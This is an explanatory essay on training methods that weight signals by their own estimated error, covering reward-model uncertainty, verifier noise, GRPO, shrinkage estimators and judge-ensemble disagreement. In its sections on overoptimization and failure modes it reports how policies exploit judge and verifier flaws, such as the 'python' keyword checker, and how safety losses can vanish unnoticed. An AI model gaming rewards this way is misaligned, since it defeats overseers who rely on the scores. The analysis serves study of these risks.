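# The risks of training that adjusts itself using noisy estimates of its own error

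## How training can adjust itself to its own estimated error

A machine learning model learns through many small changes to its parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs. The direction of each change comes from a signal, such as a human label, a reward, one term of a loss (the quantity that training reduces), or a score from another model acting as a judge. Because signals contain mistakes, many training methods compute an error estimate, a number for how biased, noisy or uncertain a signal is. They use it to set the signal's weight, which determines how much the signal counts in the next update. This saves people from choosing weights by hand and often produces better models, but it also makes the update depend on an estimate that can be wrong. The risk is greatest when the weight controls a safeguard, a part of training meant to limit the harm from a flawed signal. A mistaken estimate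 can then cause a silent failure, disabling the safeguard while the usual measurements still look normal.

### The loop

Training of this kind runs in a loop. The training code receives a signal, estimates how wrong it is, and turns that estimate into a weight. The weighted signal changes the model, and the changed model produces the answers, actions or predictions from which the code makes its next estimate. Each estimate therefore depends in part on the ones before it.

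A compact example comes from *Calibration-risk routing for controlled world-model adaptation* (2026). The setting is a controller that practises inside a world model, a network that predicts what state will follow an action. For each real step the method measures the squared gap e between the predicted and the observed next state, and computes a confidence

c = 1 / (1 + e/τ),

where τ is a running average of the median error in recent batches. An error equal to τ gives a confidence of one half; an error three times as large gives one quarter. A further network learns to forecast this confidence over the steps ahead, and its forecast helps to set the weight of steps that the world model has only imagined. The result is, in the paper's words, "a learned ranking signal, not a calibrated probability": it orders predictions from more to less trustworthy, and does not give the chance that any of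 them is right. The formula makes the difference plain. τ moves a tenth of the way toward the newest median at every update, so if all predictions became twice as bad, c would fall at first and then, some thirty updates later, stand almost where it began.

The same loop appears in different kinds of training. A company with a few hundred human ratings and a million cheap ratings from a language model can pull the human average toward the machine average, less strongly the more the two seem to differ (statisticians call this shrinkage). A driving system that learns distances and object types from one camera can give the less noisy task more weight in each update. A chatbot's developers can subtract a penalty from each reward in proportion to how much several judges disagree. A robot's training code can automatically raise the penalty for a collision whenever the measured collision rate exceeds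 a limit. If a mathematics checker rejects one correct answer in ten, training can rescale the checker's marks to compensate. A model that practises on questions without an answer key can give the most weight to the answers it is most confident in.

### Error and uncertainty

Bias is the systematic part of an error, and variance measures the part that changes from sample to sample. The expected squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance. If a judge scores essays one point too high on average, with a standard deviation of two points, its expected squared error is 1 + 4 = 5. Averaging four independent scores reduces this to 1 + 1 = 2. Averaging more scores reduces the variance further but doesn't change the bias, so the expected squared error can't fall below 1.

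How much a biased reward hurts depends on whether its error is correlated with something that training can increase. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a reward that equals the true reward plus a constant. Every value is wrong, but the ranking of outputs is right, so picking the highest-scoring output does no harm. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses length as an example of a harmful correlation. A reward model may learn that people tend to prefer longer answers, and the model under training can then produce needlessly long ones that score well but help less.

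*Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics* (Kendall, Gal and Cipolla, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty by their origin. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data, and more data removes it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from what the data cannot explain, such as noise in the labels, and remains when more data of the same kind is added. Noisy labels are a reason to give a signal less weight, whereas scarce data are a reason for caution or for collecting more. A method that mistakes scarcity for noise may therefore give less weight to the signal for which it has the least data.

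Calibration is agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, while discrimination is the ability of its confidence scores to rank right answers above wrong ones. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) describe a model that reports a confidence of 0.6 for every answer and is right 60% of the time, so it has perfect calibration but no discrimination. They also simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of questions wrong and whose confidence ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one 71% of the time (guessing would give 50%). To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, this model must also withhold 52% of its correct ones. Published results on realistic factual questions mostly lie between 70% and 85% on the same scale. A training weight built from such confidence can likewise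 be right on average but too low for many good examples.

### Rewards, verifiers and group comparison

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, produces outputs and receives rewards for them. People cannot score millions of outputs, so developers train a reward model to imitate their preferences. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of such models from ETH Zurich, describes the standard method. Annotators pick the better of two answers, and the reward model learns scores r such that the probability of preferring answer y to answer z is 1 / (1 + exp(r(z) − r(y))). If y scores 2 points higher than z, that probability is about 88%. The scores are uncertain because preference data are limited. The most common estimate of their error is ensemble disagreement, the spread of the scores that several reward models give the same output.

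Overoptimization means raising a proxy score until the quality it is meant to measure stops improving or falls. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, shows this happening with a reward model for helpfulness. The reward rises while the policy's performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, declines. For this reason, the company did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks. In the last stage of reinforcement learning, it used preference rewards only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps.

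The usual brake is a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy away from a reference model, which is often the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning. In the standard form that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes, training maximizes

reward − β log(π / π_ref),

where π is the probability that the policy gives to a piece of text, π_ref is the reference model's probability for the same text, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Text that the policy has made ten times as likely costs 2.3β. The brake is weaker than it sounds if the reference moves too. For *DeepSeek-R1* the company set β to 0.001 and replaced the reference with the current policy every 400 steps, which limits the speed of change more than the total distance.

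For mathematics and code, a verifier can replace the reward model. A verifier is a program or model that marks an answer right or wrong, for instance by comparing it with an answer key or running tests. Verifiers also make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a verifier's quality by a number J, its true positive rate minus its false positive rate. A verifier that accepts 80% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones has J = 0.7. If its mistakes depend only on whether the answer is right, the learning signal is multiplied by J, and at J = 0 the marks contain no information.

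Many reasoning models learn from such marks through GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The policy answers the same prompt several times, and each answer receives an advantage

A = (r − m) / s,

where r is the answer's reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. With two right answers out of eight, m is 0.25 and s is 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, nobody learns anything from the prompt: every advantage is zero. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that with right-or-wrong rewards the update equals s times the contrast between right and wrong answers. GRPO is therefore a mild case of the loop above, in which a spread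 estimated from a handful of answers sets how much a prompt counts.

### Why adapt at all

A fixed weight is also a guess about error, made once before training starts and usually with less information than the training run will provide. Kendall and colleagues found that a multi-task model's performance depended heavily on its loss weights, and that testing each new setting often took days. With many tasks, a thorough search by hand is impractical.

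The KL penalty is a second example, because how far the policy should move depends on how good the reward model is. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out this dependence for a simplified model and tested it with reward models trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of K, the distance the policy may move, and log M, where M is the number of comparisons. The limit K should therefore change with the size of the dataset, growing like log M, so each extra unit of distance requires about 2.7 times as many comparisons.

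Correcting for estimated error can also directly improve results. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment with a verifier that wrongly rejected answers in certain formats. Estimating the rejection rate during training and correcting for it raised the result from 20.4 to 31.2. In the same line of work, the gains were smaller with the natural mistakes of real verifiers, at 1.2 to 2.8 points. A constant weight also cannot adjust to a signal whose quality changes during the run.

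### Two ways to lose a safeguard

A safeguard that depends on an error estimate can disappear through either of two opposite mistakes.

If training underestimates uncertainty, the penalty for uncertainty will be too small. Suppose the reward is the judges' average score minus twice their estimated uncertainty. An honest answer scores 7 with an uncertainty of 0.5, so its reward is 6. Another answer exploits a flaw in the judges and scores 9, with a real uncertainty of 3. Its reward should be 3, but if its uncertainty is estimated at less than 1.5, it earns a higher reward than the honest answer.

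- Correct estimate: the honest answer gets 7 − 2 × 0.5 = 6, the exploit gets 9 − 2 × 3 = 3, and the honest answer wins.
- Estimate of 0.2 for the exploit: it gets 9 − 2 × 0.2 = 8.6 and wins.

Anyone watching this run would see rewards rise and penalties shrink, just as they would in a healthy run, where the policy moves toward outputs that the judges score reliably.

If a safety signal's estimated noise is too high, training drops the signal. Suppose the method divides each loss by its estimated noise variance, and a task loss and a safety loss each have a raw value of 1 and a true noise variance of 1.

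- Correct estimates: both weights are 1, and safety makes up half of the total.
- Estimated variance of 25 for safety: its weight is 1/25 = 0.04, and safety makes up about 4% of the total.

A log that records losses after weighting would show the safety loss falling from 1 to 0.04, as if the model had improved, even though the raw loss had not changed.

Overstating uncertainty makes the penalty on a doubtful reward stricter, but it weakens a safety loss, so neither overstating nor understating it is always safe. Designers have to know how an estimate will be used before they decide whether to round it up or down.

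### Four sources of a bad estimate

Sampling noise is the simplest source of error. Estimates from few samples are unreliable, and GRPO normally uses small groups. If a policy solves a prompt 5% of the time, about two-thirds of groups of eight contain no right answer and contribute nothing to training. Bay and Yearick calculated that on such a prompt, groups of eight deliver on average 54% of the update that very large groups would give, and that reaching 95% takes groups of 69. Noise can also bias the estimate. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that with groups of two to eight, the estimated advantage is likely to be too low on hard prompts and too high on easy ones. On the 5% prompt, only groups with at least one right answer contribute, and the apparent success rate in such a group of eight is at least 12.5%, so a right answer looks less exceptional than it is.

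Other errors do not show up in the quantity that the estimator measures. If several judges make the same mistake, they agree, so their disagreement is low even though they are all wrong. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the judges' own scores cannot reveal such a shared error without an outside measurement or further assumptions. Shared errors are not rare. *Wrong Together* (2026) attributes 58% of the error variance among language models that simulate users to mistakes that the models share. The problem extends beyond ensembles. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) points out that, for robots that learn with a predictive model, no general result guarantees that low model uncertainty means low risk of collision.

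An error estimate becomes outdated as the policy drifts and produces answers that were rare in the data behind the estimate. *DeepSeekMath* noted that an old reward model may no longer suit the current policy, and tried retraining it on fresh outputs mixed with 10% of older data. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without an answer key that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one. For the strong generator, J can therefore be at most 0.17, and a correction that still used the estimate from the weak generator would trust the verifier's marks far too much. These figures come from comparing generators, not from a training run, so how fast J falls during training remains uncertain. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeatedly retraining reward models on new human feedback slows overoptimization, but the gains get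 smaller each time.

Optimizing against the estimator is worse than drift because it moves the policy specifically toward the estimator's errors. Even if a judge's errors average zero over all answers, the highest-scoring of many answers will tend to be one that the judge overrates. Afrin and Shihab show that, under standard assumptions about extreme errors, an ensemble whose average score has error variance v has an expected overstatement of at most √(2v log K) for the best of K answers. With v = 1, that limit is 3.0 for a hundred answers and 4.3 for ten thousand, even though the average error estimated before selection would be zero.

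Gupta and Joshi collect experiments that suggest how much this matters in training. In one, a policy trained with rewards flipped at random on 40% of questions scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. In another, on arithmetic tasks, a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the keyword "python" reduced the share of correct first attempts from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a flaw of this kind took effect only half the time, the policy did not exploit it. The sources of error can also combine, most easily when the policy supplies its own signal. In a run that rewarded agreement with the policy's own majority answer, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising.

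## Theory: weighting a biased source by its estimated bias

The simplest case of the loop is shrinkage of a single number, such as pulling the average of a few hundred human ratings of a chatbot toward the average of a million machine ratings. The human ratings are the trusted data, unbiased but noisy, while the machine ratings have almost no noise but an unknown bias. The goal is to combine them in a way that minimizes the expected squared error. Most of the theory comes from medical statisticians, who face the same problem when they have a small randomized trial and a large database of patient records.

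### The ideal weight

Let u be the trusted estimate, with variance σ_u², and let b be the cheap estimate, with variance σ_b² and bias μ. The combined estimate is

(1 − λ)u + λb,

where λ is the weight on the cheap source. If the two sources err independently, the expected squared error is

(1 − λ)²σ_u² + λ²(μ² + σ_b²).

The first term is the noise that remains from the trusted data, and the second is the noise and bias that come in with the cheap data. At the minimum the derivative with respect to λ is zero, so (1 − λ)σ_u² = λ(μ² + σ_b²), which gives

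λ* = σ_u² / (μ² + σ_u² + σ_b²).

When the two errors are correlated, the covariance comes off the numerator once and off the denominator twice.

If both variances are 1, one unit is one standard error of the trusted estimate. Without bias, the ideal weight is 1/2 and the expected squared error falls from 1 to 0.5. With a bias of 3, the ideal weight is 1/11 and the error falls only to about 0.91. Even a badly biased source can therefore reduce the error slightly if the developer knows its bias exactly.

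### The gap in place of the bias

Nobody knows μ, so the weight has to use an estimate of it. Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators*, study the most direct choice, a plug-in rule that puts the squared observed gap where the squared bias should be:

λ̂ = σ_u² / ((b − u)² + σ_u² + σ_b²).

The gap b − u equals the bias on average, but its variance is σ_u² + σ_b², which is at least as large as the variance of u. Estimating the bias is therefore at least as hard as estimating the quantity the developer wanted, and the developer turned to the biased source because u was too noisy for that. Subtracting the estimated bias from b doesn't help, since b − (b − u) = u.

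In the example with a bias of 3, the gap follows a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 1.41. If the observed gap is 1, the plug-in weight is 1/(1 + 2) = 1/3, almost four times the ideal 1/11. The gap falls between −1 and 1 in 7.6% of samples. In half of all samples, the gap is below 3 and the weight is too high. The average weight is 0.13, compared with the ideal 0.09.

A small gap also tends to occur in samples where using the biased source increases the error. If the gap is 1 instead of 3, the two estimates have moved toward each other by 2 units, and with equal variances each accounts for half of that on average. The trusted estimate is then already 1 unit off in the direction of the bias, and giving the biased source a weight of 1/3 moves the result another third of a unit in that direction. Given a gap of 1, the expected squared error is 2.3, compared with 1.5 for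 the trusted estimate alone. The biased source therefore gets the most weight when the trusted estimate has erred toward it, which looks to the developer like agreement between the two sources.

### Where the rule helps and where it hurts

No rule can avoid this for every possible bias. Charles Stein proved in 1956 that for a single quantity with normally distributed noise, no estimator has a lower expected squared error than the sample mean for every true value. To show which biases a rule helps with and how badly it can fail for the others, Oberst and colleagues use a performance curve. It plots the expected squared error of the combined estimate, divided by that of the trusted estimate alone, against the true bias. The combination helps when this ratio is below 1, but when it is above 1 the developer would have done better to discard the biased data.

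Numerical integration over the distribution of the gap gives the following points on the curve for the example, with both variances equal to 1.

| True bias, in standard errors | Ideal weight | Error with the ideal weight | Error with the plug-in weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 1.13 |
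| 10 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.03 |

The bias at which the curve crosses 1 is the bias threshold. In the main simulation of Oberst and colleagues, which has equal variances and 1,000 observations per source, the threshold is about 2 standard errors and the worst point is between 3 and 5. A bias below the threshold does little damage, and a bias of 10 makes the gap so wide that the weight falls almost to zero. A bias between these is large enough to do damage but too small to tell apart from noise.

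The damage has a ceiling. The combined estimate equals u plus a displacement λ̂(b − u). With g for the gap, the displacement is

gσ_u² / (g² + σ_u² + σ_b²).

The distance the biased source moves the result grows with the gap g at first, peaks when g² = σ_u² + σ_b², and then shrinks. If the biased source has no noise, the peak is half a standard error of the trusted estimate u. The biased source can never move the result further than that, even if an adversary picks its value after seeing u. The expected squared error is therefore at most (1 + ½)² = 2.25 times that of the trusted estimate. With equal variances, the same argument gives 1.83. Oberst and colleagues found much smaller losses, with no increase above 27% over a wide grid of variances, correlations and sample sizes.

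A fixed weight has no such ceiling. With λ = 1/2 and a bias of 10, the expected squared error is 25.5. For a single estimate, this is a strong argument for adapting the weight, since the plug-in rule risks a loss of about a quarter to avoid an unlimited one.

The worst-case error is highest for the most attractive sources. If the cheap ratings are so numerous that their noise is negligible, the plug-in error with zero bias falls to 0.47, but the worst case rises to 1.25, and the bias below which the ratings help drops to about 1.4 standard errors. Suppose a company has 400 human ratings with a standard deviation of 2 points, so their average has a standard error of 0.1 points. Pulling that average toward the average of a million machine ratings helps if the machine's bias is below about 0.14 points. It does the most harm at a bias of around 0.28 points, though few people would notice a bias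 of either size on a ten-point scale.

Oberst and colleagues recommend simulating whether real biases fall below the threshold before combining sources. They did so for SPRINT, a trial of two blood-pressure targets, with 9,361 simulated trial patients and 100,000 simulated patient records. A hidden factor, earlier kidney disease, influenced both who received the intensive treatment and who fell ill. The plug-in rule beat the trial alone as long as the disease multiplied the odds of intensive treatment by less than about 2.7. Beyond that, the two performed about equally. The rule tolerated slightly more bias when there were fewer records, which fits the pattern that it tolerates the least bias from the least noisy sources.

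The ceiling holds only if the trusted data are unbiased, since an error shared by both sources cancels out of the gap between them. It also applies to a single estimate, whereas training makes thousands. Suppose a training run computes a fresh weight for each of 100 batches, each with its own small trusted sample, and the bias is 3 standard errors throughout. The weighting shifts most of the estimates in the same direction, by an average of 0.26 standard errors. Averaging over the batches reduces the noise but not this shift, so the averaged result has an expected squared error of about 0.076, compared with 0.01 for the trusted samples alone. That is more than seven times as large, even though the weighting adds only 10% to the expected squared error of each batch.

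Pooling the trusted samples from all 100 batches before computing the gap would avoid this. The bias would then be 30 times the standard error, and the rule would give the biased source almost no weight. But pooling only works if the bias stays the same over those batches, and it may change as the model trains.

### Other rules for the same problem

Several other rules use the same gap differently. Test-then-pool, which Yang and colleagues proposed in 2020, checks whether the gap is statistically significant. If it is, the rule discards the potentially biased source, and if not, it merges the two sources as though neither were biased.

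Clipped shrinkage comes from *Combining Observational and Experimental Datasets Using Shrinkage Estimators* (Rosenman, Basse and colleagues, 2020). The expected squared gap, μ² + σ_u² + σ_b², is the denominator of the ideal weight, so the method sets the weight to σ_u² divided by the observed squared gap, capped at 1. Rosenman and colleagues designed the rule for many quantities at once, and it is unreliable for a single quantity. In a simulation by Oberst and colleagues, the version without the cap did not beat the trusted estimate at any bias.

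Soft thresholding, from Chen and colleagues in 2021, subtracts an allowance for noise from the gap between the two estimates and treats the remainder as the bias. It corrects the biased estimate by that amount, then combines the two estimates according to their variances. If the gap is smaller than the allowance, the method treats the bias as zero.

The next table compares the rules in the running example. The test uses the conventional 5% level. The noise allowance is the one Oberst and colleagues used for 1,000 observations, about 1.3 standard deviations of the gap.

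| Rule | Weight on the cheap source at a gap of 1 | Error at bias 0 | Error at bias 3 | Error at a very large bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted data alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Plug-in | 0.33 | 0.73 | 1.10 | 1 |
| Clipped shrinkage | 1 | 0.72 | 1.33 | 1 |
| Test-then-pool | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.73 | 1 |
| Soft thresholding | 0.50 | 0.54 | 1.55 | 1.86 |
| Always average | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.75 | unlimited |

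With small exceptions, the rules that gain more when there is no bias lose more when the bias is 3. Test-then-pool does badly at that bias because a test at the 5% level misses a bias this large in 44% of samples, and the rule then gives the biased source half of the total weight. A nonsignificant difference is weak evidence of no difference. A looser test, which rejects more often, reduces both the rule's potential losses and its potential gains. When Oberst and colleagues tuned the level of the test to the estimated bias, the worst case for test-then-pool came close to that of the plug-in rule.

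Soft thresholding fails differently because it always subtracts the allowance. It undercorrects even a very large bias by the same amount, so its error never returns to 1. A developer who picked it for its good results on clean data would be left with a bias that persists however much the sources differ.

A fourth alternative, from Cheng and Cai in 2021, is the plug-in rule with the squared gap divided by a power of the sample size. With 1,000 observations and the setting that Oberst and colleagues tested, this multiplies the squared gap by 0.18, so a gap of 3 yields a weight of 0.28 instead of the plug-in rule's 0.09. The scaling makes the weight approach its ideal value when there is no bias, but it also gives more weight to biased sources.

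In simulations by Oberst and colleagues, the plug-in rule had a higher bias threshold than these alternatives at their standard settings, and none outperformed it in both the best and the worst case. Someone with good reasons to expect a tiny bias would still gain more from soft thresholding. Those reasons would have to come from outside the data, because the gap isn't enough to tell a tiny bias from one of 2 standard errors.

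### Many quantities at once

When there are three or more quantities to estimate, however, pulling all the noisy estimates toward a common point can lower their total squared error whatever the true values are. Stein showed this in work from 1956 and in a later paper with Willard James. The result looked paradoxical at the time because the quantities need not be related.

Green and Strawderman extended this in 1991 to a trusted source and a biased one. As Rosenman and colleagues set it out, there are K quantities, each with a trusted estimate of variance σ². Every trusted estimate moves toward its cheap counterpart by the same fraction,

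(K − 2)σ² / (sum of the K squared gaps),

with a cap at 1. For K of at least 3, the total expected squared error is lower than with the trusted estimates alone, for any pattern of biases. One gap says little about one bias, but the sum of many squared gaps is a fairly stable measure of how biased the cheap source is overall. The more quantities there are, the less the weight depends on luck.

Rosenman and colleagues adapted the rule to groups with unequal variances and unequal importance. Their version is sure to beat the trusted estimates if no group contributes more than a quarter of the total importance-weighted variance. This condition requires at least four groups, and a developer can check it in advance without knowing anything about the biases.

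The guarantee covers the total and nothing else. As Oberst and colleagues point out, it does not hold for any particular component. Suppose a developer rates a chatbot in ten categories, each with a trusted estimate of variance 1, and the machine ratings have negligible noise. They are unbiased in nine categories and off by 6 in the tenth. The expected sum of squared gaps is 10 + 36 = 46, so a typical weight is 8/46 = 0.17. With that weight held fixed:

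- In each of the nine good categories the error falls from 1 to 0.83² = 0.68.
- In the tenth it rises to 0.68 + (0.17 × 6)², or about 1.77.
- The total falls from 10 to 7.9.

A report on the total would show a 21% improvement, even though error in the tenth category rose by 77%. The theorem still holds, even if that category measures dangerous advice. A separate plug-in weight for that category would have reflected the gap of about 6 and given the machine little influence. Averaging over categories makes the shared weight steadier but prevents it from responding to a problem in just one of them.

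The choice of importance weights can make this worse. Rosenman and colleagues let the analyst decide how much accuracy matters in each group, and suggest group size as a default when nothing better is available. That default is reasonable for estimating an average effect, but in a safety measure it means that rare kinds of requests barely count, however harmful a mistake about them would be.

Rosenman and Miratrix (2022), in *Designing Experiments Toward Shrinkage Estimation*, prefer a rule that shrinks each trusted estimate toward the biased source in proportion to the estimate's variance. They report that it usually did better than its competitors on their medical data. An estimate from 25 trusted ratings has four times the variance of one from 100, so for the same gap between the two sources it moves four times as far. This is sensible if the biases are of similar size everywhere, but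 if the biased source is least reliable on rare cases, the largest corrections go toward its worst estimates. Rosenman and Miratrix want the trial that supplies the trusted data designed so that its results would still be usable alone if the other source turned out to be worthless.

### When the estimated spread is zero

Shrinkage with many groups depends on an estimate of how much the groups, or the biases, really differ. That estimate can be exactly zero, which makes the weights extreme.

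Rosenman, Dominici and Miratrix (2023), in *Empirical Bayes Double Shrinkage for Combining Biased and Unbiased Causal Estimates*, show how this happens with biased sources. Their method is empirical Bayes, which treats the unknown quantities as draws from a common distribution and estimates that distribution from the same data. They assume that the biases have mean zero and variance γ². One of their estimates of γ² is the average squared gap between the sources minus the part that noise should explain, or zero if that is negative. When the estimate is zero, the formula weights both sources by their variances alone, as if the biased source had no bias. For the single quantity with a true bias of 3, the estimate would be zero in 13% of samples, and in those samples the biased source would get a weight of 1/2.

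The same thing happens in ordinary statistics with groups such as schools or hospitals. In *Avoiding Boundary Estimates in Linear Mixed Models Through Weakly Informative Priors*, Chung, Rabe-Hesketh and colleagues (2012) simulated ten groups whose true means had a standard deviation of 0.5, each measured with a noise of 1. The usual method, maximum likelihood, picks the value that makes the observed data most probable. It estimated the spread between groups as zero in 37% of cases. Shrinkage is then complete, so every group gets the same estimate.

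The eight-schools study, which Donald Rubin analyzed in 1981, is a well-known example. Each of eight American high schools ran its own randomized experiment on coaching for the SAT, a college entrance test.

| School | Estimated effect, in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 15 |
| B | 8 | 10 |
| C | −3 | 16 |
| D | 7 | 11 |
| E | −1 | 9 |
| F | 1 | 11 |
| G | 18 | 10 |
| H | 12 | 18 |

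The estimates range from −3 to 28, but the standard errors are so large that noise alone would normally produce more variation. The sum of squared deviations from the common mean, each divided by its squared standard error, is 4.7, and its expected value would be 7 if the schools' true effects were equal. Morris and Tang (2011), in *Estimating Random Effects via Adjustment for Density Maximization*, cite these schools as a case in which the estimated variance between groups is zero. When stephens999 (2018) ran an adaptive shrinkage program on the data in an online worked example, all eight estimates came out as 7.69, including those for school A, originally 28, and school C, originally −3.

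Complete pooling could be right here. *ebnm* (2021), which presents software for this kind of estimation, describes the data as consistent with no variation between schools, but they are also consistent with a good deal of variation. If the true effects had a standard deviation of 10 points, the data would be only about 3.4 times less likely than if the effects were all equal, with the common mean refitted. Gelman (2011), a statistician and co-author of the work with Chung, explains on his blog that a variance estimate of zero usually reflects how little information the data contain about the variance, not certainty that the variance is small.

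The output does not show this, because the most doubtful step in the analysis makes every result look more precise. The pooled mean of the eight schools has a standard error of 4.1 points, while the schools' own standard errors run from 9 to 18. Morris and Tang report that even when the estimated variance is above zero, intervals that should contain the truth 95% of the time may do so only 50 to 80% of the time, because the usual formulas treat the estimated variance as the true one. Chung and colleagues describe a study of American voters in which the link between income and party choice differed by state. For one election year the estimated variance of the unexplained differences was zero, so the model appeared to predict each state's slope perfectly, which they saw no reason to believe.

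If a developer corrected a judge model separately for each language, a zero estimate would replace all those corrections with a single one. Languages in which the judge is unusually lenient would lose their own corrections, and the reported uncertainty would fall.

The shrinkage factor for a group with noise variance V and between-group variance A is B = V/(V + A), so estimating A as zero gives B = 1, which means complete pooling. B is a convex function of A, so underestimating A raises B by more than overestimating A by the same amount lowers it. Even an unbiased estimate of A therefore gives too much shrinkage on average. The James–Stein rule compensates by using k − 2 in place of the number of groups k. Morris and Tang also show that with equal noise in every group, the estimate of A is zero more than half the time when the true A is below 2V/(3k).

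Their remedy is to multiply the likelihood by A before maximizing it. The product is zero at A = 0, so the maximum can't be there. Chung, Rabe-Hesketh and colleagues (2013), in *A Nondegenerate Penalized Likelihood Estimator for Variance Parameters in Multilevel Models*, make a gentler correction by multiplying by the square root of A. When the ordinary estimate is zero, theirs is about one standard error above zero, a value still consistent with the data.

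One of Morris and Tang's examples shows how much this choice matters. Ten groups each have a noise variance of 1, and their squared deviations from a known mean sum to 8, where noise alone would give 10 on average.

- Maximum likelihood gives A = 0, so B = 1 and every group loses its own estimate.
- The square-root penalty gives A = 1/3, so B = 0.75.
- Morris and Tang's adjustment gives A = 0.64, so B = 0.61.

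All three use the same ten measurements. The penalties encode the belief that groups are rarely identical, but add no information about the groups. They keep some weight on each group's own estimate when the data are too weak to show whether the groups differ. As the number of groups grows, the estimates converge and the penalty stops mattering.

*Maximum softly-penalized likelihood for mixed effects logistic regression* (2022) found that in models of yes-or-no outcomes, a penalty of this family prevented estimates of zero for the variance between groups but still allowed infinite ones. An infinite variance means no shrinkage, so each group's estimate relies only on its own few observations. The paper proposes a penalty that rules out both extremes. A developer who guards only against zero could still end up with weights that ignore every source but the noisiest.

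## Theory: errors that disagreement cannot reveal

Shrinkage measures bias by comparing easily obtained data with trusted data. In a training run that scores millions of outputs, most outputs have no trusted measurement, so developers often rely on disagreement among an ensemble of judges instead. Disagreement reveals mistakes that judges make separately, but not those they all make.

### Shared and individual error

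Afrin and Shihab write the score that judge j gives an answer as

r_j = q + b_j + e_j.

Here q is the answer's true quality, b_j is the judge's leniency on that prompt, and e_j is an error that varies from answer to answer. Leniency is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it doesn't affect which answer wins, but e_j can. In the simplest case, e_j is the sum of two independent parts, e_j = c + u_j. The first, c, is the error the judges share, such as a common tendency to overrate long answers, and u_j is the judge's individual error.

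Averaging J judges leaves c intact and divides the variance of u by J:

error variance of the average = Var(c) + Var(u)/J.

Disagreement D is the mean squared distance of the scores from their average. The shared error cancels out of that distance, so with equally lenient judges

expected D = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J.

If each judge has error variance σ² and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ, then Var(c) = ρσ² and Var(u) = (1 − ρ)σ². The two formulas become

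- error variance of the average: σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)
- expected disagreement: σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

With five judges, σ² = 1 and a correlation of 0, the average has an error variance of 0.2 and the expected disagreement is 0.8. Increasing the correlation to 0.8 raises the error variance to 0.84 but lowers the expected disagreement to 0.16.

The two quantities add up to σ² in both cases because of an identity that Krogh and Vedelsby showed in 1995. As *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses* (2022) explains, the squared error of an average equals the average squared error of its members minus their disagreement. Disagreement measures how much error the averaging has removed. The remaining error also depends on how wrong the members are, which disagreement alone can't show because its formula doesn't include the correct answer.

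Disagreement can still be a good gauge of error if the correlation stays constant, because disagreement and the error variance of the average are then both proportional to σ². With five independent judges, a developer could check some answers against trusted data and find that the error variance of the average is a quarter of the disagreement. If the correlation later rose to 0.8, a disagreement of 0.16 would give an estimated error variance of 0.04, when the true value is 0.84. Optimization could cause such a rise, because exploiting an error that all five judges share raises the average score by the full error, while exploiting one judge's individual error raises it by only a fifth of that error.

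Adding judges of the same kind helps little. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average of a thousand judges would still have about 80% of a single judge's error variance.

The problem extends beyond judges. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, trained an ensemble of small neural networks on a curve that is hard to learn at one end, where the data have almost no noise. Regularization, which keeps a network from fitting its data too closely, made the networks miss the curve there in a similar way. The networks' disagreement stayed low, and their estimates of the noise in the data were too high because they included these misses. A training method that gives less weight to apparently noisy data would then neglect the data the model most needs to learn from.

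### Why more scores do not help

Afrin and Shihab's proof that scores alone cannot identify the shared error takes only a few lines. Choose any function h of the answer whose average over answers is zero. Add h to the true quality and subtract it from every judge's error:

q′ = q + h and e′_j = e_j − h.

The scores are the same in both worlds, since q′ + b_j + e′_j = q + b_j + e_j. The disagreement is therefore also the same, but the error of the average differs by h. No statistic computed from the scores can distinguish the two worlds, however many answers the judges score.

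Suppose five judges give a flattering answer scores of 7, 8, 8, 8 and 9. If its true quality is 8, their errors are −1, 0, 0, 0 and 1. If its true quality is 5, their errors are 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4. The average score of 8 is right in the first case and 3 points too high in the second, but the spread of the scores is the same in both.

Separating quality from errors that judges share requires an outside measurement or an assumption about how errors behave. In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) assume that quality causes the strongest variation that judges share, so their method treats weaker shared patterns, such as a preference for length, as distortions. It reduced aggregation error by up to 26.8% on public benchmarks. The assumption is riskier for a policy trained against the same judges, because its answers may differ mostly in how well they exploit a flaw in the judges. Where the assumption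 may fail, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify quality.

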